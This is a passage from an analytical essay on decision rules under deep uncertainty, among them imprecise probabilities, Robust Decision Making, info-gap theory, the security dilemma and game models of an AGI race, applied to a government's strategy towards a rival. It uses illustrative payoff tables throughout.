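The chooser cares only about money, knows that she will be offered A and then B, and learns nothing in between. Accepting both guarantees her $5, so she should never refuse both. But if *h* lies between 0.1 and 0.7, bet A has an expected value between −$2.50 and $12.50, and bet B between −$7.50 and $7.50. Under a permissive rule like Levi's, she may refuse either one, so she may refuse both. According to Elga, Levi accepted this and held that nobody has to use the same probability for two separate decisions.

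A government could make the same mistake. Suppose it turns down a joint research project that would benefit it if its rival is restrained, because the evidence is inconclusive. Later it turns down a shelter programme that would benefit it if the rival is aggressive, for the same reason. Accepting both might have left it better off with either type of rival.

Elga considers several ways to forbid the double refusal and rejects them all. The midpoint rule would require the chooser to price every bet exactly, but she has a range because the evidence doesn't support exact figures. If she narrowed her range after refusing A, she would be changing her opinion of the rival without new evidence. A rule against bad plans or sequences would forbid her to refuse B after refusing A but allow her to refuse it if it were the only bet on offer, even though the money at stake in B is the same. He concludes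 that a perfectly rational person has precise probabilities.

Elga later withdrew part of the argument in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), conceding that someone who follows maxmin and looks ahead will accept both bets. With the range of 0.1 to 0.7, if she refuses A she will also refuse B, because B alone could have an expected value as low as −$7.50. If she accepts A, she will then accept B to guarantee the $5. Since she prefers $5 to nothing, she accepts A. But Elga adds that maxmin sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information, so the rule is still open to Al-Najjar and Weinstein's objection.

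The same correction makes the midpoint rule look worse. Elga credits Sarah Moss with showing that someone who follows it may bet in ways that fit no precise probabilities. Suppose there are three rival types, and each of three analysts gives a different type a probability of 0.6 and the other two 0.2 each. The midpoint for every type is 0.4, so the three midpoints add up to 1.2. Someone who priced bets at the midpoints would pay 40 cents for a $1 ticket on each type, spending $1.20 to win $1. The running example avoids this problem only because it has two types, whose midpoints add up to 1.

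Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Elga assumes that the chooser knows which offers are coming, but governments seldom do. A chooser who doesn't know that B will follow A can refuse A without planning to turn down a sure gain. The bets are a good reason to judge related policies together when they arrive together, but a weaker reason to settle on one value of *h*.

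### Where the range ends

Somebody still has to choose the limits of the range, and 0.7 may be as hard to defend as any single value of *h*. As long as the upper limit is below 0.78, maxmin picks whichever option would be best if *h* were exactly at that limit. An agency that wants containment therefore only has to persuade people that an *h* above 0.60 can't be ruled out, not that the rival is probably aggressive.

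The smooth rule is also sensitive to the limits. If the more pessimistic of the two agencies lowers its estimate from 0.7 to 0.6, the logarithmic version favours engagement over defence by 56.4 to 55.1. Elga mentions the philosopher Scott Sturgeon's suggestion that the limits should be vague. Vague limits reflect the evidence better, but if the upper limit is somewhere around 0.60, the chooser cannot say whether maxmin favours defence or containment.

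Small errors near a threshold do little harm under expected utility, but they can matter more with ranges, where only the options' worst cases are nearly equal. If the upper limit moves from 0.59 to 0.61, maxmin switches from defence to containment, although the two have almost the same lowest expected utility, about 46. If *h* turns out to have been 0.1, that switch will have lost the chooser 12.5 points.

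## Stress-testing strategies across many futures

The ranges so far have covered only *h*, while the payoffs stayed mostly fixed. But an analyst who is unsure about *h* has just as much reason to doubt that an attack has a 60% chance of working, or that export controls would delay the rival for long. Varying all these assumptions together produces too many combinations to check by hand, but a computer can test thousands of them.

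### Robust Decision Making

Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed Robust Decision Making (RDM) around 2000 to make use of that capacity. Most of the methods described so far begin by settling what to believe about the future and then pick an option. An RDM analyst begins with the options and looks for the futures in which each one fails:

1. Frame the decision by listing the goals, the candidate strategies, the uncertain inputs and a model that connects them.
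2. Run every strategy through a large number of cases, each with a different combination of inputs.
3. Find the conditions under which each strategy misses its goals, usually with an algorithm that looks for a short description of the failures.
4. Add hedges, meaning changes that protect a strategy under those conditions.
5. Compare the strategies again, and repeat if necessary.

Mogensen and Thorstad describe an early application by David Robalino and Robert Lempert (2000), who asked whether governments should subsidise clean technology as well as tax carbon. Their model simulated a varied population of energy users whose choices affected the economy and, through it, each other. Some inputs had well-established values, such as the pre-industrial level of carbon dioxide, about 280 parts per million. The evidence gave only a range for others, such as the elasticity of economic growth with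 respect to energy costs, which could be anywhere from 0 to 0.1.

Robalino and Lempert used a search algorithm to choose 1,611 combinations of inputs to represent the plausible futures. They then varied the five inputs that mattered most and measured each policy's regret. The combined policy did better than the tax alone if serious climate damage and certain departures from textbook economics were both at least moderately likely. One such departure was that users learned about a new technology by adopting it. Finally, they searched the remaining inputs for counterexamples and found none.

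Sometimes the analyst can work backwards from a required result. Helgeson gives the example of Boston's reservoirs, which had to meet the city's full demand for water with 95% reliability. The analysts calculated which combinations of temperature and rainfall would push the existing system below that level. Climate scientists then had to judge only how likely the climate was to become "too dry" in this sense, without forecasting it in detail. The drawback is that "too dry" covers both a slight shortfall and a severe one.

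### A stress test of the four options

The same steps apply to the running example. Suppose the chooser wants an expected utility of at least 40, and the analyst varies five inputs. All values are illustrative.

| Input | Values tried | Options affected |
|---|---|---|
| *h* | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | all four |
| Chance that sabotage works | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | pre-empt |
| Chance that a failed attack escalates to war | 0.5, 1 | pre-empt |
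| Lead time that containment buys against an aggressive rival | little (payoff 20), much (payoff 40) | contain |
| Extra risk of catastrophe from haste | 0, 0.2 | defend, contain |

A failed attack that does not escalate is worth 30. The risk from haste applies to defence and containment because either may lead the chooser to rush its own AI programme to stay ahead. Since catastrophe is worth 0, an extra risk of 0.2 cuts both payoffs by a fifth. The five inputs give 5 × 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 160 cases.

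| Option | Cases worth at least 40 | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Defend | 112 (70%) | *h* is 0.9, or 0.7 with extra risk from haste |
| Engage | 96 (60%) | *h* is 0.7 or more |
| Contain | 80 (50%) | *h* is 0.5 or more and containment buys little time or haste adds risk; if both, *h* of 0.3 is enough |
| Pre-empt | 48 (30%) | *h* is 0.3 or less; nearly always if sabotage has at most a 0.4 chance of working |

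The last column is more useful than the percentages because it shows what the chooser should worry about under each option. Defence, for instance, has a weakness that the chooser can fix. Suppose a law against skipping safety tests removes the extra risk from haste but lowers the score by 1 point in every case. Defence then succeeds in 128 cases (80%) and fails only when *h* is 0.9. The same law raises the number of cases where containment succeeds to 112. Engagement gains nothing from the law, because a deal already lets both sides go slowly.

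A real study would use a much more detailed model and thousands of cases. It would also let the inputs affect one another. For example, a rival that expects sabotage to work may be quicker to escalate.

### Info-gap: how wrong can the estimate be?

Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, developed a method that starts from a single best estimate. In info-gap decision theory, the chooser states the worst result she could accept and picks the option that would still deliver it if the estimate were badly wrong. With an estimate of *h* = 0.4 and a required payoff *r*, an option's robustness is

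robustness(option, *r*) = largest error *e* such that EU(option, *h*) ≥ *r* for every *h* within *e* of 0.4

If the chooser requires at least 50, for example, defence qualifies when 70 − 40*h* ≥ 50, so *h* can be at most 0.5. Its robustness is therefore 0.10.

| Required payoff | Engage | Defend | Contain | Pre-empt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.19 | 0.35 | **any error** | fails |
| 50 | 0.07 | **0.10** | fails | fails |
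| 55 | **0.01** | fails | fails | fails |

"Fails" means that the option misses the requirement even if the estimate is exactly right. For requirements up to 30, defence and containment both tolerate any error. Containment alone is the most robust option from 30 to 46, defence from 46 to about 52, and engagement from about 52 to 56. Above 56, every option fails. The ranking therefore depends on the required level. A chooser who wants more has to pick an option that tolerates less error. At 55, for example, engagement misses the requirement if *h* is just 0.42.

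The chooser no longer has to say how wide the range for *h* is, but someone still has to set the requirement. Setting it may be easier if it reflects a real need, such as keeping the government in place. Otherwise, a minister who favours containment can get it chosen by asking for 45 instead of 50, without mentioning the rival.

In *Uncertainty and Deterrence*, Ben-Haim applies the method to the choice between starting a war and holding back. Holding back looks better on the best available evidence, but it might turn out much worse than attacking if that evidence is badly wrong. He calls this an innovation dilemma, by analogy with a new technology that is expected to perform better than the old one but is less well understood. A government that insists on very little damage should hold back, while one that can accept more may find that attacking keeps the damage below its limit over a wider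 range of errors in the evidence.

Ben-Haim's historical example is Israel's decision to attack in June 1967. In February 1960 Egypt had moved two divisions into the Sinai and then withdrawn them without a war, and its moves in May 1967 looked similar at first. President Lyndon Johnson had made clear that the United States would not support an Israeli attack. But the Arab forces were far larger than in 1960, and a surprise strike on Israel's few vulnerable airfields could have been disastrous. Attacking also carried risks, particularly over American support, but Ben-Haim judges that its outcome was less uncertain than that of waiting. On 4 June, 12 of 14 ministers voted for war.

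The example is weak evidence for the method, because Ben-Haim does not claim the ministers reasoned this way and his graphs have no numbers. If the cabinet had voted to wait, an analyst could have explained that vote equally well by saying the ministers would accept only a little damage.

The analysis shows that uncertainty can make war more or less likely, contrary to the common assumption that its effect is always the same. Uncertainty about what will happen if a state holds back makes attacking more attractive, while uncertainty about the attack itself makes it less attractive.

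Ben-Haim also compares only two options, which he admits is rarely realistic, and leaving out options can lead to a worse choice. Suppose a cabinet in the running example considers only engagement and pre-emption and would accept any payoff of at least 20. Pre-emption meets that threshold for any *h*, while engagement falls short once *h* exceeds 0.82, so the cabinet attacks. But defence and containment also meet it for any *h*, and both are worth more than an attack if *h* equals its estimate of 0.4.

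### Signposts and triggers

Some hedges are plans to change course. These adaptive plans have a first move, signposts to watch, and triggers, which are the levels at which a prepared change takes effect. For example, Robalino and Lempert's technology subsidy ended once the technology reached a target market share, or if it had not reached a minimum share after a set number of years.

Planners can find signposts by looking for load-bearing assumptions, the ones whose failure would make the whole plan fail. For engagement, the main one is that the rival keeps the deal. Suppose the chooser engages but switches to containment if inspectors report cheating. They catch an aggressive rival 70% of the time, and the chooser then gets 35, a little less than the usual 40 because containment starts late. They wrongly accuse a restrained rival 10% of the time, which leaves the chooser with 50. The plan's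 payoffs are

restrained rival: 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 50 = 86

aggressive rival: 0.7 × 35 + 0.3 × 5 = 26

At *h* = 0.4 the plan has an expected utility of 62, compared with 56 for plain engagement. It beats all four original options when *h* is between 0.16 and 0.69. If the chooser requires an expected utility of at least 50, the plan can tolerate an error of 0.20, twice as much as defence can.

The plan's value depends on how many aggressive rivals the inspectors catch. If they catch only 20%, the plan is worth 56 at *h* = 0.4, the same as engagement without inspectors. If they catch fewer, the false alarms make it worse than engagement alone. A rival that knows the trigger may cheat just below it, and one that can hide its programme may give no signal until it is too late to contain it. Even a clear signal is useless if the government in power ignores the plan. Robalino and Lempert did not examine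 how a legislature could make its successors follow the plan they studied.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests two triggers for revising plans that assume AGI is a long way off: AI independently completing software projects that last several weeks, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. A chooser could use these to judge how much time it has, but not what the rival wants. A trigger for revising *h* has to be something that one rival type is more likely to do than the other, and blocking an inspection that the deal allows might qualify.

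An adaptive plan also works only if the strategies it might switch to remain available. A government that has let its export-control agency close cannot start containment at short notice. Frelinger and Mueller propose a strategy called Rideout, and one of its aims is to keep long-term options open.

### Sniedovich's objection to info-gap

Moshe Sniedovich, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, has long argued that info-gap is a form of Wald's older maximin rule, restricted to worst cases near the estimate. Info-gap is meant for severe uncertainty, when the estimate may be little better than a guess, so he thinks this is the wrong place to look for them.

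The running table supports the first part of the charge. If the chooser requires at least 50, info-gap selects defence, which tolerates an error of 0.10. Maxmin expected utility over the corresponding range, 0.3 to 0.5, also selects defence. The methods agree because, at the largest error that info-gap's choice can tolerate, only that option still meets the requirement in its worst case, so it also has the best worst case.

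Ben-Haim replies to the general comparison with worst-case rules, though not to Sniedovich by name, by describing a case where the two methods disagree. Two people may agree that uncertainty is large and that attacking has the better worst case. If one of them must keep damage below a level that only holding back is likely to achieve, she should still hold back. Similarly, in the running table, maximin selects containment over the full range of *h* from 0 to 1, but a chooser who needs 50 should prefer defence, because containment falls short of 50 even if the estimate is right.

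This shows that info-gap can differ from maximin over a range fixed in advance. It does not refute Sniedovich, because info-gap still gives the same answer as maximin over some range. Ben-Haim adds a way to derive that range from what the chooser needs.

The second part of the charge is more serious. Suppose the chooser demands 45. Starting from an estimate of 0.4, containment is the most robust option, but starting from 0.9, only pre-emption meets her demand. If she has no good reason to prefer one estimate to the other, the method gives her none to attack or to refrain. She can repeat the calculation from several estimates and see whether the answer changes, but she is then stress-testing across many futures, much as in RDM. Some results hold from any starting estimate. For example, containment always guarantees at least 40, because it is worth at least that much against both types.

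### Robust satisficing: a norm or a useful habit?

Both methods often lead to robust satisficing, choosing the option that performs well enough under the widest range of assumptions. Mogensen and Thorstad ask whether this is a standard of rational choice or a rule of thumb that tends to work. Defending it as a rule of thumb would require a record of good results, and RDM is too new to have one for decisions whose effects take decades to appear. They conclude that the case for robust satisficing has to rest on argument.

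Their argument for robust satisficing treats each probability in the chooser's range as a voter. Under the domain criterion, each voter backs only the option that is best at that probability. Under robust satisficing, each voter approves every option that is acceptable at that probability. This is approval voting, in which similar candidates do not split the vote. Engagement won under the domain criterion with 57% of the range from 0.1 to 0.7, against 26% for defence. If the analyst lists three slightly different treaties and each is best on a third of engagement's share, each gets 19% and defence wins. Under robust satisficing, a voter that approves one treaty would normally approve all three.

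This advantage depends on how the chooser defines "good enough". RDM analysts often define it as low regret, but regret depends on which options are available. Suppose an option passes if its expected utility is within 15 points of the best. Defence then passes on 82% of the full range of *h* and containment on 71%. If a ban on deals removes engagement, containment passes on the whole range and defence on 93%, so the ranking reverses, as it did under minimax regret.

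Mogensen and Thorstad therefore prefer a fixed threshold, such as an expected utility of 45, because each option then passes or fails on its own payoffs. They add that a catastrophe is just as catastrophic when nothing better was possible. Lempert and colleagues defend using regret by arguing that leaders want choices that won't look foolish in retrospect. That political concern is real, but it matters less when the worst outcome is losing the state.

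With a fixed threshold of 40, a chooser seems free to pick a badly run version of containment worth 50 and 40 over one worth 55 and 40. Mogensen and Thorstad answer that robust satisficing can be one requirement among several, so the chooser can still rule out such dominated options.

A harder problem is how to measure "the widest range". In the stress test above, engagement succeeded in 60% of cases, but it would have succeeded in 20% if the analyst had instead tried *h* at 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. Counting cases, like using the domain criterion, amounts to assuming that all cases are equally likely.

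Mogensen and Thorstad consider a reply that applies to sets of probabilities. If no probability in the set is uniquely correct, then measuring part of the set is not the same as estimating how likely that part is to contain the correct one. They are unsure how persuasive this reply is, and it does not help an analyst who counts futures, because exactly one future will happen. They also note that other voting systems might do better than approval voting without needing a threshold.

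These objections matter much less when RDM is used to explore a decision. Engagement falls below 40 once *h* passes 0.59, however many cases the analyst runs on either side of that value. Lempert and colleagues themselves write that RDM does not determine the best strategy and is meant to show decision-makers the main trade-offs.

### Applications to AI strategy

No published study seems to apply RDM or info-gap to choosing a strategy towards a rival close to AGI. Existing work mostly recommends such methods or borrows parts of them. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that regulators facing deep uncertainty should be able to act early, adjust quickly as conditions change, and set risk thresholds suited to complex systems. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) cites RAND's guide to RDM and a handbook on deep uncertainty. *Artificial General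 Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* advises governments to use forecasts to structure scenarios, not as point estimates to optimise around. It also calls for independent stress tests of the models that shape expectations about AI.

*Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) comes closer to running many cases, because it uses generative AI to rewrite and evaluate scenarios at scale. However, it assesses AI policies rather than strategies towards a rival, and its results depend on how well an AI system can judge a policy's effects from a written story.

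Other researchers use human players. Girven reports that his team has run 52 two-hour sessions, each based on one of nine AGI crisis scenarios, totaling more than 1,400 player hours. Players can hesitate, argue and invent options that no programmer thought of, but 52 sessions are too few to cover even the 160 combinations in the small test above.

The model would be the hardest part of a full RDM study. Robalino and Lempert could discard any combination of inputs that did not reproduce fifty years of economic growth and energy use. No rivalry over AGI has yet ended, so an analyst would have no comparable record for ruling out implausible cases.

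## When the rival reacts to the choice

In each case, the stress test used the same value of *h* for all four options. That can produce the wrong ranking if an option changes the rival. At *h* = 0.65, containment has an expected utility of 45.25 and defence 44, so the chooser picks containment. But suppose export controls convince some restrained leaders that they must dominate or be dominated, and *h* rises to 0.75. Containment is then worth only 43.75, while defence would have left *h* at 0.65 and been worth 44.

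One remedy is to estimate *h* separately for each option. If containment raises *h* by *d*, containment beats defence only if *h* started above 0.60 + 0.6*d*. With *d* = 0.1, the threshold is 0.66.

This remedy fails for pre-emption, whose expected utility, 20 + 30*h*, rises with *h*. An attack that made every rival aggressive would score 50, because its score would include the benefit of removing a danger that the attack itself had created. The analyst can avoid the problem by sorting rivals by how they would respond to each option, so that the column probabilities no longer depend on the row. In this version of the running table, 10% of rivals are restrained unless the chooser contains them.

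| Option | Always restrained (0.25) | Restrained unless contained (0.10) | Aggressive (0.65) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-empt | 20 | 20 | 50 | 39.5 |
| Contain | 55 | 40 | 40 | 43.75 |
| Defend | 70 | 70 | 30 | **44** |
| Engage | 90 | 90 | 5 | 34.75 |

The rival's reaction can also favour engagement. Suppose 15 of the 65 percentage points in the last column belong to rivals that are aggressive only out of fear and would keep a deal if the chooser offered one. Engagement is then worth 47.5 and ranks first. Other rivals might take the same offer as a sign of weakness, so the analyst needs a theory of why rivals react as they do.

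### Protection that looks like a threat

The best-known theory is the security dilemma, which Jervis (1978) defines in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* as the problem that many of the ways a state makes itself safer make others less safe. Bars on a house's windows threaten only burglars, but a navy that protects a state's shipping can also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade.

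States tend to notice the threat a rival poses to them but overlook the threat they pose to the rival. Before the First World War, the British Foreign Secretary, Edward Grey, argued that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory could bring Britain nearer to Berlin. Jervis calls the British position half correct. Germany did build its fleet against Britain, but the British often forgot that their own navy threatened German colonies and trade. A government that restricts chip exports to protect its lead could likewise overlook how the restrictions look to its rival.

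Jervis also describes a 1903 British army memorandum about a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum compared what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, and it recommended building. It omitted the case in which neither country built. An analyst who lists only "we race", "they race" and "both race" likewise omits the case in which neither side races.

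Jervis says that the fear of being exploited drives the dilemma more than anything else. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was hard to invade and politically stable, so it could wait until an adversary's intentions were clear. Austria had strong neighbours and feared revolution at home. It interfered early in other countries' affairs because it would already have been in grave danger by the time an aggressor revealed itself.

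This gives defence an advantage that the running table leaves out. A chooser that can survive being cheated doesn't have to guess what the rival will do, because it can watch and then respond. Its calm may also make the rival less afraid. But Jervis adds that if a state is safe because it is much stronger than everyone else, it can use that safety to exploit others, and they will arm. A state is in the best position when it could bear being cheated but would still lose a great deal if cooperation collapsed.

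The dilemma is especially severe when offensive capabilities are hard to tell from defensive ones, as they are with AI. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that AI's civilian and military uses are closely integrated and often work identically, so inspectors would have to look into military and economic secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" whose standards, such as distinct hardware or verifiable watermarks, would make military systems recognisable. That would help a state show that a new data centre is harmless, but only to rivals who trust the markings.

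### Fear of a first strike

A rival may also attack because it thinks the chooser is about to. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether this fear could reinforce itself even if both sides were rational. The version in his book *The Strategy of Conflict* opens with a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or thinks the other expects him to.

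Schelling (1980) reduces this to a small game. Peace is worth 1 to each side and a simultaneous attack 0. A successful surprise attack is worth *s* to the attacker and −*s* to the victim, with *s* below 1, so both prefer peace. (Schelling writes *h* for this gain, which has nothing to do with the *h* used here.) There is also a probability *P* that the other side attacks when it shouldn't, through irrationality or by accident. Waiting is then worth (1 − *P*) − *Ps* and attacking (1 − *P*)*s*, so waiting is better only if

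*P* < 1 − *s*

With *s* = 0.5, the limit is 0.5. If *P* is 0.2, waiting is worth 0.7 and attacking 0.4. If *P* is 0.6, waiting is worth 0.1 and attacking 0.2.

In the model, fear raises the risk of war suddenly, at a limit, although Schelling had expected it to multiply the risk gradually. Below the limit, each side allows for the other's possible madness and still waits. Once either side's *P* passes its limit, both attack, because the saner side knows it should strike first and the other side knows this too. Small rises in *h* might therefore make no difference to a rival's conduct for a long time, until one changes it completely.

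The gradual effect appears when warning systems are imperfect. Each side must decide how much evidence of an attack it needs before it retaliates. If it requires less, it misses fewer real attacks but responds to more false alarms. A side that grows more worried requires less evidence. This makes a mistaken attack more likely, so the other side has good reason to require less evidence too. Depending on the numbers, this cycle either settles down or keeps escalating. Even when it settles, both sides would usually be safer with less sensitive systems. They may be unable to agree on this, because neither can see what standard of evidence the other will apply in a crisis.

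A government that watches a rival for signs of approaching superintelligence has to choose a standard of evidence too. Some of Schelling's remedies might carry over. A side can gain by visibly giving up its ability to surprise the other. In the example with *P* = 0.6, a side that couldn't surprise its opponent would expect 0 from an attack and 0.1 from waiting, so it would wait, and the opponent would have no reason to strike first in self-defence. A richer side may also gain by paying for the other's warning system. Schelling compares the two sides to distrustful partners who each keep a padlock on their shared vault, and says that if one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him.

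### When knowing the rival's aims is not enough

War can be rational even when each side knows exactly what the other wants, as Fearon shows in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. Knowing the rival's aims therefore may not solve the chooser's problem, although much of the advice so far assumes it would. For example, two gunslingers may each prefer peace to a duel but most like to shoot the other in the back, and both know this. With no sheriff to enforce a truce, neither can credibly promise to keep one. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

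Expecting to meet again does not help the gunslingers either, because a threat to punish cheating works only if the victim survives to carry it out. A decisive advantage from AGI would be like the shot in the back if it left the victim unable to respond.

Fearon states when the problem makes peace impossible. Two states, A and B, divide something worth 1, and A's share is *x*. State A wins a war with probability *p*f if it strikes first and *p*s if it strikes second, and the war costs the two sides *C*A and *C*B. Each side must get at least as much from peace as it could get by attacking, which requires

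*p*f − *C*A ≤ *x* ≤ *p*s + *C*B

No such share exists if *p*f − *p*s > *C*A + *C*B. Suppose A wins 70% of the time if it strikes first and 30% if it strikes second. If war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, A needs a share of at least 0.6, but B will not let it have more than 0.4. Both would be better off at peace with half each, but each would then gain by attacking first. If war reduces each side's payoff by 0.25, any share for A between 0.45 and 0.55 keeps the peace.

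On this account, nuclear weapons help keep the peace by making war very destructive. A covert sabotage campaign would make peace harder to keep if it seemed likely to do the attacker little harm and worked only as a surprise.

Powell (2006) argues that the same mechanism lies behind preventive war. A rising state cannot commit to not using its future strength, so a declining state may prefer to fight while it still can. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's theory to a race for superintelligence and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war, mainly because of commitment problems. Burdette and Demelash judged the risk low in absolute terms. Fearon's condition doesn't settle the disagreement, because it specifies when an attack would be rational but not how often that happens.

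Fearon's other main cause of war is private information that a state has reason to misrepresent. In 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, so they refused to compromise. The Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had about a 50% chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and a good plan, but the Russians would not have believed it if it had simply told them so, and explaining the plan would have spoiled it. A country with a secret lead in AI could face the same choice between being underestimated and giving its lead away.

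### A model of the race

In Schelling's and Fearon's models, the danger is an attack, but a race to AGI could be disastrous without one. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model two countries that each choose between a normal pace of development (here called restraint) and a faster pace that neglects safety (haste). Restraint does not mean stopping, because in the model exactly one country is certain to develop AGI first.

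The country that comes first gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one is hasty, the restrained country comes first with probability *x*, which is below 0.5. If either country is hasty, both lose *c* because of the extra risk of catastrophe.

Haste raises a country's chance of being first by 0.5 − *x*, whether the other country is restrained or hasty. The gain from haste is therefore

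*g* = (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*)

With the illustrative values *A* = 100, *B* = 40 and *x* = 0.3, haste raises the chance of winning by 0.2. Winning is worth 60 more than coming second, so *g* = 0.2 × 60 = 12. The table gives one country's payoffs.

| Own pace, rival's pace | Payoff | *c* = 8 | *c* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restraint, restraint | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* | 70 | 70 |
| Haste, restraint | (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c* | 74 | 62 |
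| Restraint, haste | *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c* | 50 | 38 |
| Haste, haste | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* − *c* | 62 | 50 |

When *c* is 8, a country does better by hurrying whatever its rival does. It gets 74 instead of 70 against a restrained rival, and 62 instead of 50 against a hasty one. Both countries therefore hurry and get 62 each, though each would have got 70 if neither had hurried. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it occurs whenever *g* is greater than *c*.

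When *c* is 20, haste against a restrained rival yields only 62, so mutual restraint is stable. Mutual haste is stable too, because a country that slows down alone drops from 50 to 38. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game. Jervis uses Rousseau's version, the Stag Hunt, in which hunters who work together catch a stag, but a hunter who expects another to leave and chase a rabbit does better to chase one too.

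A greater danger makes mutual restraint possible but does not guarantee it, because the countries still have to trust each other to show restraint.

### How much trust restraint needs

Two further results follow from the payoff table, although Abraham and colleagues do not state either of them. The first is a break-even probability for the coordination game. Let *q* be the probability that the rival restrains itself. Haste always gains *g*, and it adds the cost *c* only if the rival is restrained, since a hasty rival has brought the cost already. Restraint is therefore better when *qc* > *g*, or

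*q* > *g*/*c*

With *c* = 20, restraint is the better choice if *q* is above 12/20 = 0.6. At *q* = 0.7, restraint is worth 60.4 and haste 58.4. With *c* = 8, *q* would have to be above 12/8 = 1.5, which is impossible for a probability, so haste is better at any level of trust.

The second result is that maximin recommends haste whatever the value of *c*, even if *c* represents the end of civilisation. The worst case for both choices is a hasty rival, and there haste is worth 70 − *c* and restraint 58 − *c*, so haste is always better by 12. Minimax regret is less extreme. When *c* is above 12, the maximum regret is 12 for restraint and *c* − 12 for haste, so the rule recommends restraint once *c* is above 24.

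This is the maximin choice because one hasty country is assumed to bring the whole loss. If a second hasty country adds more than 12 points to that loss, the maximin choice becomes restraint. Whether it adds that much depends partly on where the danger comes from. If the danger lies only in the AGI that arrives first, a country that restrains itself against a hasty rival still has a 30% chance of preventing the loss. The payoffs when only one country is hasty would then include only 0.7*c*, and restraint would be the better choice against a hasty rival if *c* were above 40. A cautious leader should therefore settle where the danger comes from before adopting a rule such as maximin.

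The model also has no place for *h*. Both countries know all the payoffs, and the payoffs are the same for both. To put the rival's aims back in, let *B* be worth 90 behind a restrained winner and 5 behind an aggressive one, as in the running table's engagement row. The gain from haste becomes

*g* = 0.2 × (100 − 90 + 85*h*) = 2 + 17*h*

With *c* = 20, restraint requires *q* above 0.27 if *h* is 0.2, and above 0.78 if *h* is 0.8. Fear of the rival's aims therefore raises the trust that restraint requires, and it usually also lowers the trust available, since an aggressive rival is more likely to hurry.

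### Does it matter how bad losing would be?

Another LessWrong essay, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, starts from a different picture of restraint. If both sides pause, nobody builds superintelligence and nothing happens. If a side builds it first, it gains *W*, unless it loses control of its AI, which happens with probability *k* and costs everyone *D*. Building while the other side pauses is then worth (1 − *k*)*W* − *kD*. That is worse than pausing if

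*k* > *W*/(*W* + *D*)

If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the race stops being a prisoner's dilemma once *k* passes 10%. The essay replies to people such as Aschenbrenner, who think any arms-control agreement would be extremely unstable in a tight race.

This condition does not depend on how bad losing is, whereas in Abraham and colleagues' RAND model, a worse second place increases the gain from haste. The models differ because they treat restraint differently. In the RAND model, someone always gets AGI, so a country that restrains itself alongside its rival still has a 50% chance of losing. In the essay's model, restraint by both sides ends the race, so neither can lose it.

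How bad losing would be still affects how much one must trust the rival for pausing to be the better choice. With *W* = 1, *D* = 9 and *k* = 0.2, the rival must pause with probability above 0.44 if losing is as bad as winning is good, and above 0.62 if losing is three times as bad. Aschenbrenner's fear of falling behind is therefore a reason to want more assurance, but it doesn't prove that no agreement could hold. The essay identifies verification and assurance as the hard part.

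### Racing over many rounds

Countries can change their pace during a race, so Abraham and colleagues also study a game with many rounds. In each round, AGI fails to appear with probability *p*. If it doesn't appear, the countries get some interim benefit from their progress and choose again. The game ends once AGI arrives.

If each country fixes its pace at the start, mutual restraint is stable when

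(*g* − *c*) × (1 − *p*)/*p* < *C* − *F*

where *C* is the interim benefit per round from mutual restraint and *F* is the benefit from being the only hasty country. With *g* = 12 and *c* = 8, restraint must bring an extra 4 points a round if *p* is 0.5, but only about 0.44 if *p* is 0.9. Safer products that sell better could therefore sustain restraint while AGI is unlikely to arrive soon.

Countries that can react to each other may do better. Under a "grim trigger" strategy, both show restraint until one hurries, after which both hurry for good. Suppose the interim benefits are the same for every choice, so only AGI matters. With *c* = 8, a country that keeps showing restraint expects 70. Hurrying yields 74 if AGI arrives in that round and 62 if it doesn't, because the rival then hurries too. If *p* is the probability that AGI doesn't arrive in that round, the expected payoff from hurrying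 is 74 − 12*p*, which is below 70 when *p* is above 1/3. The threat of a permanent race can therefore maintain restraint even in a prisoner's dilemma.

But the threat of punishment weakens as AGI gets nearer. Once the chance of AGI in the next round is above two-thirds, a country that breaks the deal will probably have won before its rival can punish it, and both countries are back in the gunslingers' position. Abraham and colleagues keep *p* fixed and leave a changing *p* for later work. If both countries could see that point coming, the agreement might fail even earlier, because each would know that the other planned to break it in the last safe round and would want to break it one round sooner. Punishment also requires each country to detect the other's haste in time, so the length of a round depends partly on how good verification is.

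Relaxing several of the game's other simplifying assumptions could change it. A country that comes second might learn from the leader's mistakes and end up better off. Haste might cause small accidents and a public backlash, which would slow the hasty country down. One country might be able to shift the risks onto others. The United States and China might also draw different conclusions about the danger from the same information. Real races also include companies and more than two states.

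### Sabotage and first strikes

Root adds the option of interfering with the other side. In his first game, the United States and China play once. Mutual cooperation would bring the highest economic growth, but sabotage is the better choice whatever the other country does, so each sabotages the other.

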